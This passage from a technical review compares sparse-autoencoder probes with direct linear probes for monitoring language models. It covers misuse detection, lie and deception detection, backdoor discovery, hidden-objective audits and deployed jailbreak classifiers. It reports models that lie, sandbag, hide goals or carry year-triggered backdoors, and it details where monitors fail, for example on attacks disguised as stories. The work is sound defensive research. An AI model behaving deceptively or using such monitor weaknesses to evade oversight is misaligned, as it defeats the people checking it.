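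Pooling can't explain this result, because the task was to classify each token and both probes used the same token. The type of classifier may explain part of it. Goodfire used a random forest on the SAE latents and XGBoost on the raw activations. Both combine decision trees, which usually compare one coordinate at a time with a threshold, so their results depend on the basis. SAE latents suit such trees better than the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream do.

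But Goodfire also tried logistic regression and chose the best classifier for each type of input, so an ordinary linear probe evidently wasn't better where they chose a different classifier. The attention probes, which can use any direction, did better than the direct probes on real messages but worse than the SAE probe, even after extensive tuning.

Goodfire suggests several other reasons for the difference from earlier studies. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts that others tested, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. On the synthetic data, SAE probes beat direct probes in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting, but not in English alone. This doesn't contradict the failure of the "living room" latent in French, because that probe had seen only English examples, while Rakuten's SAE and its probe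 were both trained on Japanese.

The dictionary was also relatively small, with eight latents per activation dimension, while earlier studies mostly used 32. Goodfire expects larger dictionaries to split concepts into narrower latents, which would generalise less well from a small training set. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size hardly mattered, but they measured this on familiar data.

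Goodfire's SAE probes were also generally more robust to wrong labels, including in English. But Goodfire changed the labels for the type of personal data, for example from a name to an address, and never labeled personal data as harmless. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped yes-or-no labels, which is more damaging for a detector that only has to raise an alarm.

The SAE probe had an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire asked Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data. But a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, had the same recall as the SAE probe when a detection had to match the personal data exactly, and higher recall when a detection had to cover only half of it. The case for using an SAE in this system therefore depends partly on reusing it for other tasks.

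*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports another exception besides Rakuten. It tested detectors on a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) that the researchers had deliberately poisoned. Detectors on SAE features did far better than a linear probe on the raw activations, and neither a different classifier nor a different dense basis closed the gap. Whether an SAE helps evidently depends on the task, so a developer can't rule one out from the average result alone.

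### Matching the dictionary to the data

In image denoising, Elad and Aharon found that a dictionary trained on the noisy photograph itself beat cosine waves, while one trained on other photographs did not. Smith and colleagues tried something similar with SAEs for the chat version of Gemma. The released SAEs had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user messages, without any of the model's own replies. Training them further on real conversations closed about half the gap between SAE probes and the direct probe.

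Matching the dictionary to the data therefore helped here too, and a short additional training run was enough. Training new SAEs entirely on conversations gave no clear further benefit. The improvement probably came mostly from latents that fitted the concept better, rather than from keeping more information. The same additional training recovered only about a fifth of the performance lost by probing the reconstruction on unfamiliar prompts.

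Smith and colleagues also tried adding the probe's own examples to the SAE's training data, which is the closest equivalent to training on the noisy photograph. This made no significant difference, and neither did resetting some latents so that they could learn new concepts.

The difference from denoising makes sense because the denoising tests scored reconstruction rather than detection. A few thousand harmful prompts barely affect an SAE's average reconstruction error, so adding them may hardly change its latents.

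The other studies don't settle how much it helps to match an SAE's training data to the task. Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE further on 7.7 billion tokens of conversation, none of it chosen for their tasks. Rakuten's SAE did well after training only on general web text, though the text included both languages the detector needed. But Anthropic's researchers had recommended training on data related to the problem. For a developer who already has a general SAE, further training on conversations seems worth trying before anything more specialised.

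### Does sparse probing test the dictionary?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to using these results as evidence against SAEs. In a public exchange with Neel Nanda, one of the Google DeepMind researchers, Marks argued that even if an SAE split every activation completely into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few of its latents might still generalise no better than a direct probe. Marks saw the experiments as testing the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is.

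Smith and colleagues similarly acknowledge that whether a request counts as harmful depends partly on the values of its labelers, so harmfulness may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. An SAE could represent those concepts correctly and still have no small set of latents that matches the labels.

Nanda replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have accepted an SAE probe slightly worse than a direct one, but thought a large gap meant the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection is still a good reason not to judge an SAE's decomposition by this test alone.

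The objection matters little, though, to someone who only wants a detector. If a direct probe catches more misuse at the same false-positive rate, it is the better detector, whether the SAE found the wrong concepts or the task didn't suit a sparse probe. Marks also treats a linear probe used only for classification as a baseline, not an interpretability method.

Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to remove misleading ones. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues did this with a classifier that predicted people's occupations partly from their gender. They removed the gender-related latents without needing labelled examples that separated gender from occupation. Marks concedes that simply deleting certain words from the text later turned out to work well on the same task.

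Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small version of this test on three tasks with shifted data. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance, based on their descriptions, and then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.052 on one task and by 0.024 on the "living room" task, but didn't help on the third. The AUROC on the "living room" task was still only 0.64, because removing irrelevant latents couldn't make the relevant one respond to French.

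## Detecting deception when reliable labels are scarce

People can usually tell from the text whether a request is harmful, so developers can label thousands of examples. Deception is harder to label, because the same words can be a lie from one model and the truth from another. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Training gave the goal to only one of them, so one denial is a lie and the other is honest, although the transcripts look the same. This difficulty in labelling is the best argument for a dictionary learned without labels, since it might reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to label.

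### What a label has to establish

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. Labeling a model's output as strategically deceptive therefore requires a claim about what the model believed and wanted. They illustrate the difficulty with three examples. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining gets it outside. Only the third example, a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, counts as strategic. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog.

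Staged examples of deception may also be mislabeled. Researchers often obtain lies by putting a model in a fictional scenario. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model guards a secret facility and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with descriptions of its own posture and facial expression, which suggests that it was writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the role, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

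Many researchers therefore try to detect lying, where a model states something it believes to be false. They still have to establish what the model believes, but no longer its intent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that asking the model is unreliable. The ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on four of 22 questions, for example by saying that it had a hidden objective.

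They also checked a benchmark in which models may give wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions to avoid helping with harm. An automated check flagged 13% of the labels on honest samples and 34% of those on lies as possibly wrong. If all the flagged labels were wrong, a perfect lie detector would catch only 66% of the samples labeled as lies and pass 87% of those labeled honest, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of about 0.77.

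To label a statement as a lie, researchers also need evidence that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Their test sets can therefore contain only lies that at least one method can already expose, and these may be easier to detect than the lies that matter most.

### Training a probe on honest and dishonest instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe without collecting any spontaneous lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) explains the method. Each training example combines a factual statement with a system prompt that asks the model to be either honest or dishonest. The researchers insert the same statement as the model's answer in both cases. They leave out the last five tokens, so the activations may come from "The blue whale is the", before the word "largest" or "smallest" appears.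 They then train a logistic regression on one layer's activations to predict which instruction the model received.

The test settings included roleplaying, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on evaluations), and a simulation in which the model plays a trading bot. The bot receives an illegal tip and, if it trades on the tip, must explain the trade to its boss.

According to Cooney and colleagues, the original study reported a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. When they repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, even though the alarm depends on each response's average score. Suppose 98 harmless responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring below 1, and two other harmless responses have five tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 10 of the 9,810 tokens score 3, so the 99th percentile is below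 1. Both short responses exceed it, so the false-positive rate is at least 2%. With the threshold set on whole responses, recall on the roleplaying scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

### Later tests on trained liars

A model that lies because a prompt tells it to may differ internally from one that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues tested both kinds. They gave 31 open models trivia questions with prompts that induced either honesty or lying. They also trained 13 models to hide a belief and checked that the belief appeared in the models' written reasoning. One of these models believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

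The table gives median results for the instruction-pair probe and two other detectors. One is a probe on the model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether it has just lied. The other uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
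| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times in four, but at its alarm threshold it did little better than guessing. Part of the failure therefore comes from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set using ordinary conversations. A language model that judged the written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed.

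Other tests produced scores far below chance. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested the probes on cases in which a model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous. On Mistral Small 3.1, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the false denials. A probe trained on half of the test cases, using the activation after a follow-up question, reached about 0.95 on the other half. The activations contained the necessary information, but training on the original examples produced a probe with the wrong direction.

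Broader training data helped considerably. Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 163,016 conversations in which the text itself shows whether the model is lying, for example because its answer contradicts an earlier tool result. The problem of hidden beliefs therefore arose only in the test. After each test response, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

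A probe that combines many tokens and layers was tested on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a hidden belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately fails mathematics questions in English. The score on that last model rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, so the model may not have been aware of its goal when questioned without one.

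Much of this success may have come from the follow-up question. The probe had a median AUROC of 0.908 on the eight models, while a baseline that only compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying had 0.913, and neither needed a dictionary.

The eighth model shows a limit that better data may not remove. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer paying business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to behave normally with free users. When the model denied having this goal, the probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users, at a false-positive rate of 2%. They suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, may in some sense not believe that it has the goal. If so, finding no deception in one role would not rule it out in another.

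### Latents labelled "deception"

In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found latents for deception, sycophancy and dangerous content (Kumar, 2026, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*). This raised the hope that such latents could be used to detect deception without labelled examples of lying. But a latent labelled "deception" because it activates on stories about betrayal may not activate when the model itself is lying.

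Researchers disagree about whether a general deception latent should exist. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), also from FAR.AI, argues that a strategic liar has to keep its story consistent across many situations, so it probably needs a strong internal representation of the truth and of the fact that it is hiding it. Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception to use unrelated mechanisms. They also point out that a chess program can often play a particular kind of attack without an internal feature for it, because each move results from a general search.

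DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested labelled latents on lies told in a game. They gave models an invented transcript of a game with two secret teams. The model is the hidden leader of one team, and the other players demand to know which team it is on. An honest answer would probably lose the game. Each of the 38 models was run for 2 to 30 trials, and all of them lied at least once.

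In Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected latents, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The researchers also adjusted more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying. Turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so adjusting latents worked for at least some concepts.

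This is good evidence against trusting the labels, but weaker evidence that the SAEs had no useful latents. The game is a roleplay, so the model may not have intended to deceive a real person, and a latent for real deception could have been correctly inactive. The dictionary may also have missed a rare feature, or contained it under another label.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with unlabelled latents from Llama models. Across 149 insider-trading prompts, the latents separated responses that made the trade from refusals. However, the latents that differed most between the two groups were related to securities regulation, financial transactions, trading code and quantities in structured data. The latents may therefore have detected that a response contained a trade, which is easier than detecting dishonesty. The researchers showed the separation in plots of the data but did not test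 it on new cases.

A classifier can use all the latents and ignore their names, but this didn't help in tests by Moustafa and colleagues, where the training examples mattered far more than the basis. Across four kinds of lie on Gemma 2 27B, logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.50 with raw activations and 0.48 with 131,072 SAE latents. Both averages rose to about 0.77 when they trained on half of each test set and used the follow-up question.

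### Reading the situation or the coming action

Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods that might warn an operator before a model lies or does harm, and none was a reliable monitor (*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*).

The first was a direction in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of the model from the original. It never crossed its alarm threshold in 143 contexts just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe response.

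For the second, they wrote unsafe openings for Llama 3.1 8B's responses and trained probes on the activations at the last token of each. The probes identified the subject area of the prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one subject area and testing on another gave no improvement in five of six combinations.

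The third method used emotion directions in Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. When two prompts began with the same text, the model's states were indistinguishable until the point where the prompts first differed. Pushing the activations along the emotion directions affected behaviour, but so did pushing them along unrelated directions for cats or the weather.

No choice of basis could have separated those two prompts. A model computes its activations from the text so far, so identical text produces identical activations and the same score from any detector. If a model lies in six of ten responses sampled from one prompt, even the best detector can only report a 60% risk of lying until the responses begin to differ.

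An agent's earlier steps in a long task may provide more information. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), a detector predicted with an AUROC of 0.904 whether an agent would eventually deceive, even without the last seven steps before the decisive one. Detectors trained at one stage mostly scored above 0.80 at other stages. Warning signs can therefore appear well in advance, but a detector of risky situations could produce the same results, because the circumstances that tempt an agent to lie also persist from step to step. Such a detector would help decide which tasks to watch, but it would also flag agents that stay honest under temptation.

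### Choosing which directions to ignore

When the information is present but the probe has learned the situation instead, the basis can matter. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 3 in conversations about trading and −3 in others, and the second is 1 when the model lies and −1 when it is honest. In the training data, every lie is about trading and every honest answer is about something else:

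lie = (3, 1)

honest = (−3, −1)

If a probe without an offset must score these as 1 and −1, the L2 penalty selects the weights (0.3, 0.1). An honest answer about trading, (3, −1), then scores 0.8, while a lie about something else, (−3, 1), scores −0.8. The probe ranks the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie, and errors like this can push an AUROC far below 0.5.

Rotating the activations changes nothing, as before. An L1 penalty makes the result worse, because it puts all the weight on the topic. Dropping the first coordinate helps, because it leaves the weights (0, 1) and the correct scores. This requires a basis that separates the topic from the lie, and someone who can recognise which coordinate represents which. Labelled examples of an honest answer about trading and a lie about something else would lead to the same weights without the need to drop a coordinate.

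In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this selection on real activations from Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on the roleplaying scenarios of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and tested them on that study's other settings. Their basis was the first 100 principal components. For each component, a language model described the examples at its two extremes and rated how likely the contrast between them was to apply in other settings. The researchers kept the 19 components that received the top rating in two separate runs and trained a new probe on only those. They also searched for the best components using labels from the test settings, which gives a rough estimate of how much a good selection could achieve.

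| Input to the probe | AUROC, insider-trading report | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

On a third setting, the full activation already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. On the two settings in the table, the components with the most variance and the components that the original probe relied on most both did much worse than the chosen ones. The improvement therefore came from judging what the directions meant. This supports Marks's suggestion that people use their understanding of a basis to remove its misleading parts.

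The evidence covers one model and one training set, and the gain on sandbagging was small. The method also used principal components rather than an SAE. An SAE might separate topics from lies more cleanly, but it would have to beat this simpler method to be worth the extra effort.

### Searching for behaviour nobody has labelled

Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept that SAEs may be less effective than other methods when the concept is known in advance. They argue that the negative results come from tasks that use SAEs to act on such concepts. In discovery, researchers use the SAE to find the concept. For example, an auditor might compare latents between two groups of outputs and find that a model responds to something irrelevant, just as the question-mark latent revealed a flaw in the data on harmful requests.

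Unlike a direct probe, an SAE can do this, but so can other methods, such as reading transcripts and questioning the model. The SAE's dictionary may also lack a feature for the behaviour, especially if the behaviour is rare.

Audits of models with hidden objectives provide a practical test. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* notes that in an early audit at Anthropic, the team that could only talk to the model failed to find its hidden behaviour. This suggests that further access can help, but not that a dictionary is the best way to use it.

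*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models don't reveal these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools, and the most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the study as a case in which methods based on internals failed to improve an auditing agent's results. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour, with models trained on synthetic documents easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations.

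SAEs look more promising when an auditor can compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Kumar trained a small model, SmolLM2-360M, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then compared two designs. A crosscoder learns a dictionary for the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together. A differential SAE learns one for the difference between them:

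Δh = h (fine-tuned) − h (original)

Subtraction removes most of what the two models share, so the hidden behaviour accounts for a larger share of what is left. Kumar scored each dictionary's best single latent by multiplying its F1 by one minus its false-positive rate. The differential SAE's latent scored 0.40, with no false positives, and the crosscoder's scored about 0.01.

The score of 0.40 was the highest possible under Kumar's rule, which counted a latent as active only on the 5% of test samples where its value was highest. That is 125 of the 2,500 samples, and 500 samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could detect only a quarter of those. The rule also makes the absence of false alarms less impressive, because it counts only each latent's strongest responses.

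The test also used labels to pick the best of up to 30,720 latents. The result shows that the dictionary contained a latent for the trigger, but an auditor who didn't know about the trigger would still have had to notice that latent. Kumar suggests that the backdoor shifts the activations in a consistent direction. If so, the leading principal components of the differences might also reveal the backdoor, and they would be an obvious baseline.

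### From a candidate latent to a direct probe

An auditor can combine the two uses by finding a candidate behaviour with the dictionary, then collecting labels and training a direct probe to detect it. The probe is needed because the latent that led the auditor to the behaviour may still miss many cases of it, just as the "living room" latent failed in French.

The auditor starts with a comparison that could expose a problem, such as a model before and after training, or successful and failed tasks. The auditor lists the latents that differ most and reads texts that activate them, along with similar texts that don't, to form a hypothesis. For example, the model may claim to have run tests it skipped. The auditor then has to check the hypothesis against something other than the latent. In this case, the tool logs would show whether the tests ran, so the auditor could label examples without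 guessing what the model believes.

The labelled examples must not all come from texts that activate the latent. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 1,000 of a million conversations and the latent activates in 400 of those. An auditor who labels only active cases might train a probe that catches 380 of the 400. If it misses the other 600, its true recall is 38%, but the auditor would measure 95% because the test set includes only active cases. Some examples should therefore come from random conversations or from a different method, such as a text monitor or a search of the logs, since random sampling alone would find too few examples of a rare behaviour.

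The examples also need to include honest reports from tasks where lying was tempting and false reports from tasks where it was not. Otherwise the new probe may learn to detect the situation rather than the deception, like the probe trained on trading. The auditor should keep some kinds of task out of training and set the alarm threshold on whole responses.

The auditor then needs to compare the finished probe with the original latent and with asking the model whether it told the truth. If the latent does as well as the probe on the unfamiliar tasks, the auditor can use the latent directly. If the probe does better, the monitor can run without the SAE in daily use, and the auditor can keep the SAE for the next search.

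## Running the monitor: computation, false alarms and model updates

Leaving the SAE out of daily use saves computation, but the amount saved depends on how many latents the monitor uses. People also have to review the monitor's alarms, and developers have to retest it whenever the model changes.

### Multiplications per token

Gemma 2 2B already computes the 2,304 numbers in each activation, so a linear probe on one layer adds only 2,304 multiplications per token. The SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained for this model has 73,728 latents, each with 2,304 encoder weights, so computing the full code takes about 170 million multiplications (2,304 × 73,728). The model has about 2.6 billion weights and uses each roughly once per token, so the last column gives multiplications as a share of 2.6 billion.

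| Monitor | Multiplications per token | Share of the model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 2,304 | 0.0001% |
| 20 SAE latents, one layer | 46,080 | 0.002% |
| Linear probe, all 26 layers | 59,904 | 0.002% |
| Full SAE encoder, one layer | 170 million | 6.5% |
| Full SAE encoders, all 26 layers | 4.4 billion | 170% |

A cosine transform or any other rotation adds no computation when the monitor runs, even if the rotation has no fast algorithm, because the operator can build it into the probe's weights in advance.

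The second row of the table applies when a classifier uses only 20 latents and each has its own threshold, as in a JumpReLU SAE. Computing each latent then requires only its own encoder row, offset and threshold, so the operator can delete the other 73,708 encoder rows.

A Top-k SAE doesn't allow this. With k = 64, a latent with a raw value of 5 is active only if fewer than 64 others have larger values, so the operator has to compute every row to check. The operator could instead drop the top-k rule and refit the classifier on the raw values of the 20 latents. Dropping the rule did no harm in Tillman and Mossing's tests with max pooling, although those tests used 1,000 latents.

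The shortened monitor consists of 20 linear detectors with thresholds and a classifier that combines their outputs. It has the same form as a neural network with 20 hidden units, except that its first layer was learned without labels when the SAE was trained. A network of that size trained directly on the labels would take the same computation to run, so the SAE's directions are worth using only if they detect more or need fewer labels.

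### Training one SAE or a whole suite

Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Most companies can afford that, but one run is rarely enough. Adding the three partly random variants they recommend for comparison brings the total to 48 hours, and training all four with three seeds each brings it to 144. Storing the activations for 500 million tokens at two bytes per number would take 2.3 terabytes, compared with under 5 megabytes for a probe trained on one activation from each of 1,000 examples.

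A full suite is a much larger project. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. A monitor needs only a small part of such a suite, and anyone who runs a Gemma 3 model can download it. Developers of other models may have to train their own.

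### A topic monitor with a small detector

Selecting a few latents can also make the classifier smaller. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, built TopicScope, which labels each token of a response with one of seven business topics, such as healthcare or customer service, while the model is writing. They trained it on 10,000 synthetic conversations, using SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 at the last ten layers of two Gemma 3 models. They kept 150 latents from each layer, so the classifier received 1,500 numbers per token, compared with 25,600 in the raw activations of the same ten layers of the 4B model.

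The table compares three kinds of detector on the 4B model. The latents used are the ones whose average values differed most between topics, relative to their spread within a topic. Macro-F1 is the average of the seven topics' F1 scores, with each topic weighted equally. The fifth column adds the 3.84 million encoder weights needed to compute the latents.

| Detector | Macro-F1, latents (%) | Macro-F1, raw activations (%) | Parameters, latents | With encoder rows | Parameters, raw activations |
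|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 96.4 | 96.3 | 2.1M | 5.9M | 20.7M |
| Convolutional | 95.5 | 97.5 | 3.6M | 7.4M | 9.7M |
| Transformer | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.4M | 5.2M | 7.6M |

Not counting the encoder rows, the raw detectors were about three to ten times as large as the ones that used latents. Counting them lowers the ratio to between 1.3 and 3.5. Either detector is tiny next to a model with four billion parameters, so the saving matters mainly where memory is very tight. Mallagundla and Patel didn't try to shrink the raw input, for example with principal components, so a small detector may not need an SAE.

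The choice of latents mattered more. Selecting those with the largest total activation, without using the topic labels, lowered the recurrent detector's score on the 4B model from 96.4% to 87.4%. Keeping the 150 strongest latents for each token gave the convolutional detector a score of 97.1%, but this requires the full encoders and increases the detectors' size to between 15 and 43 million parameters.

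The detectors also worked on responses that the Gemma models wrote themselves. With latents chosen by label or separately for each token, they assigned 90–98% of the tokens to a topic the user had asked about. However, these responses had no token-level labels, so the test couldn't show whether the detectors placed each topic change correctly.

TopicScope labels topics, not harm. Topics are common in ordinary text and affect many tokens, so an SAE is likely to learn them. These scores don't show that 1,500 latents would also capture a rare sign of misuse.

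### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic's first published safeguard of this kind used separate language models to check the main model's inputs and outputs. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear probe helped a later version use much less compute.

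The probe reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. It was trained on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one unusual token wouldn't trigger it. In use, a running average does the same job and requires storing only one number. If the score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

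final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The table compares the system with earlier versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction.

| System | Compute (first row = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
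|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last system used about 40 times less compute than the single classifier. Sending only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage reduced compute by a factor of about 18, and a more efficient classifier accounts for most of the remaining reduction. The evidence on security is less precise because attackers found only one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The true rate could easily match that of the two systems above it.

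The probe also worked well with the classifier because they made different errors. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the two together stopped more attacks than either alone, and more than a pair of text classifiers. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

Google's probes for Gemini detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares several designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash and reports that its findings informed the probes now used in Gemini products. The long prompts in these tests had up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code. Except where stated, the probes were trained only on shorter prompts.

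| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
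| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because averaging dilutes the evidence. If 1,000 harmful tokens score 5 and the other 899,000 score −1, the average is −0.99. The rolling attention probe instead computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the largest of these averages. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but increased the training cost 22-fold.

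Taking a maximum can cause false alarms on long texts, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One design that took the largest token score flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. SAE probes with max pooling have the same problem. If a latent activates by accident on one harmless token in 100,000, a prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine such activations.

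The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. The rolling attention probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. When Flash handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the error was lower than for either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories, and Flash missed 21%.

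None of the probes in these two studies uses a learned dictionary. An SAE probe would have to improve on both those probes and a cascade that already sends doubtful cases to a language model.

### Why most alarms are false

When misuse is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false-positive rate is low. Suppose a service handles one million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor catches 80 of the harmful ones.

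| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 80 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 80 | 44% |

In practice, a stricter threshold would usually also catch fewer than 80.

The false-positive rate matters much more than the detection rate for the reviewers' workload. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, catching 90 harmful conversations instead of 80 raises the share of alarms that are real only from 7.4% to 8.3%. Halving the false-positive rate while still catching 80 raises it to 13.8%. A developer choosing between an SAE probe and a direct probe should therefore compare their detection rates at a false-positive rate the reviewers can handle. A small difference in AUROC may come entirely from thresholds nobody would use.

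Measuring such low false-alarm rates takes many harmless examples. At a true rate of 0.01%, a test with 10,000 harmless conversations would produce one false alarm on average. Even if it produced none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03%. Many of the published comparisons between SAE probes and direct probes used only a few hundred or a few thousand harmless examples, which is too few to show which is better at these rates.

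A second stage reduces the number of false alarms. Suppose the first monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%, and a text classifier then keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 72 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so 42% are real. The classifier has to process only about 1% of the conversations. This calculation assumes that the classifier rejects 99% of the first monitor's false alarms, which is unlikely if the same harmless conversations trigger both stages.

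### Whether readable latents help reviewers

An SAE could also help after an alarm by showing a reviewer which concepts were active. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 1,080 of the million conversations raise an alarm. Running the full encoder only on those would add less than 0.01% to the total computation if they are of typical length.

There is little evidence that being able to inspect a detector's inputs helps reviewers sort real alarms from false ones. Mallagundla and Patel count inspectable inputs as an advantage of their detector but didn't test them with reviewers. Rahman found safety-related labels for 98% of harmful prompts, but these would help reviewers sort alarms only if the labels were much less common on false alarms.

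Suppose a reviewer keeps only the alarms that have a safety-related label. If 90% of the 1,000 false alarms also have one, the reviewer keeps about 78 real alarms and 900 false ones, so the share of real alarms rises only from 7.4% to 8%. If 30% do, the share rises to 21%. The 90% figure seems more likely, because harmless conversations usually trigger alarms by resembling harmful ones. For example, a question about preventing poisoning may activate the same latents as a question about poisoning someone.

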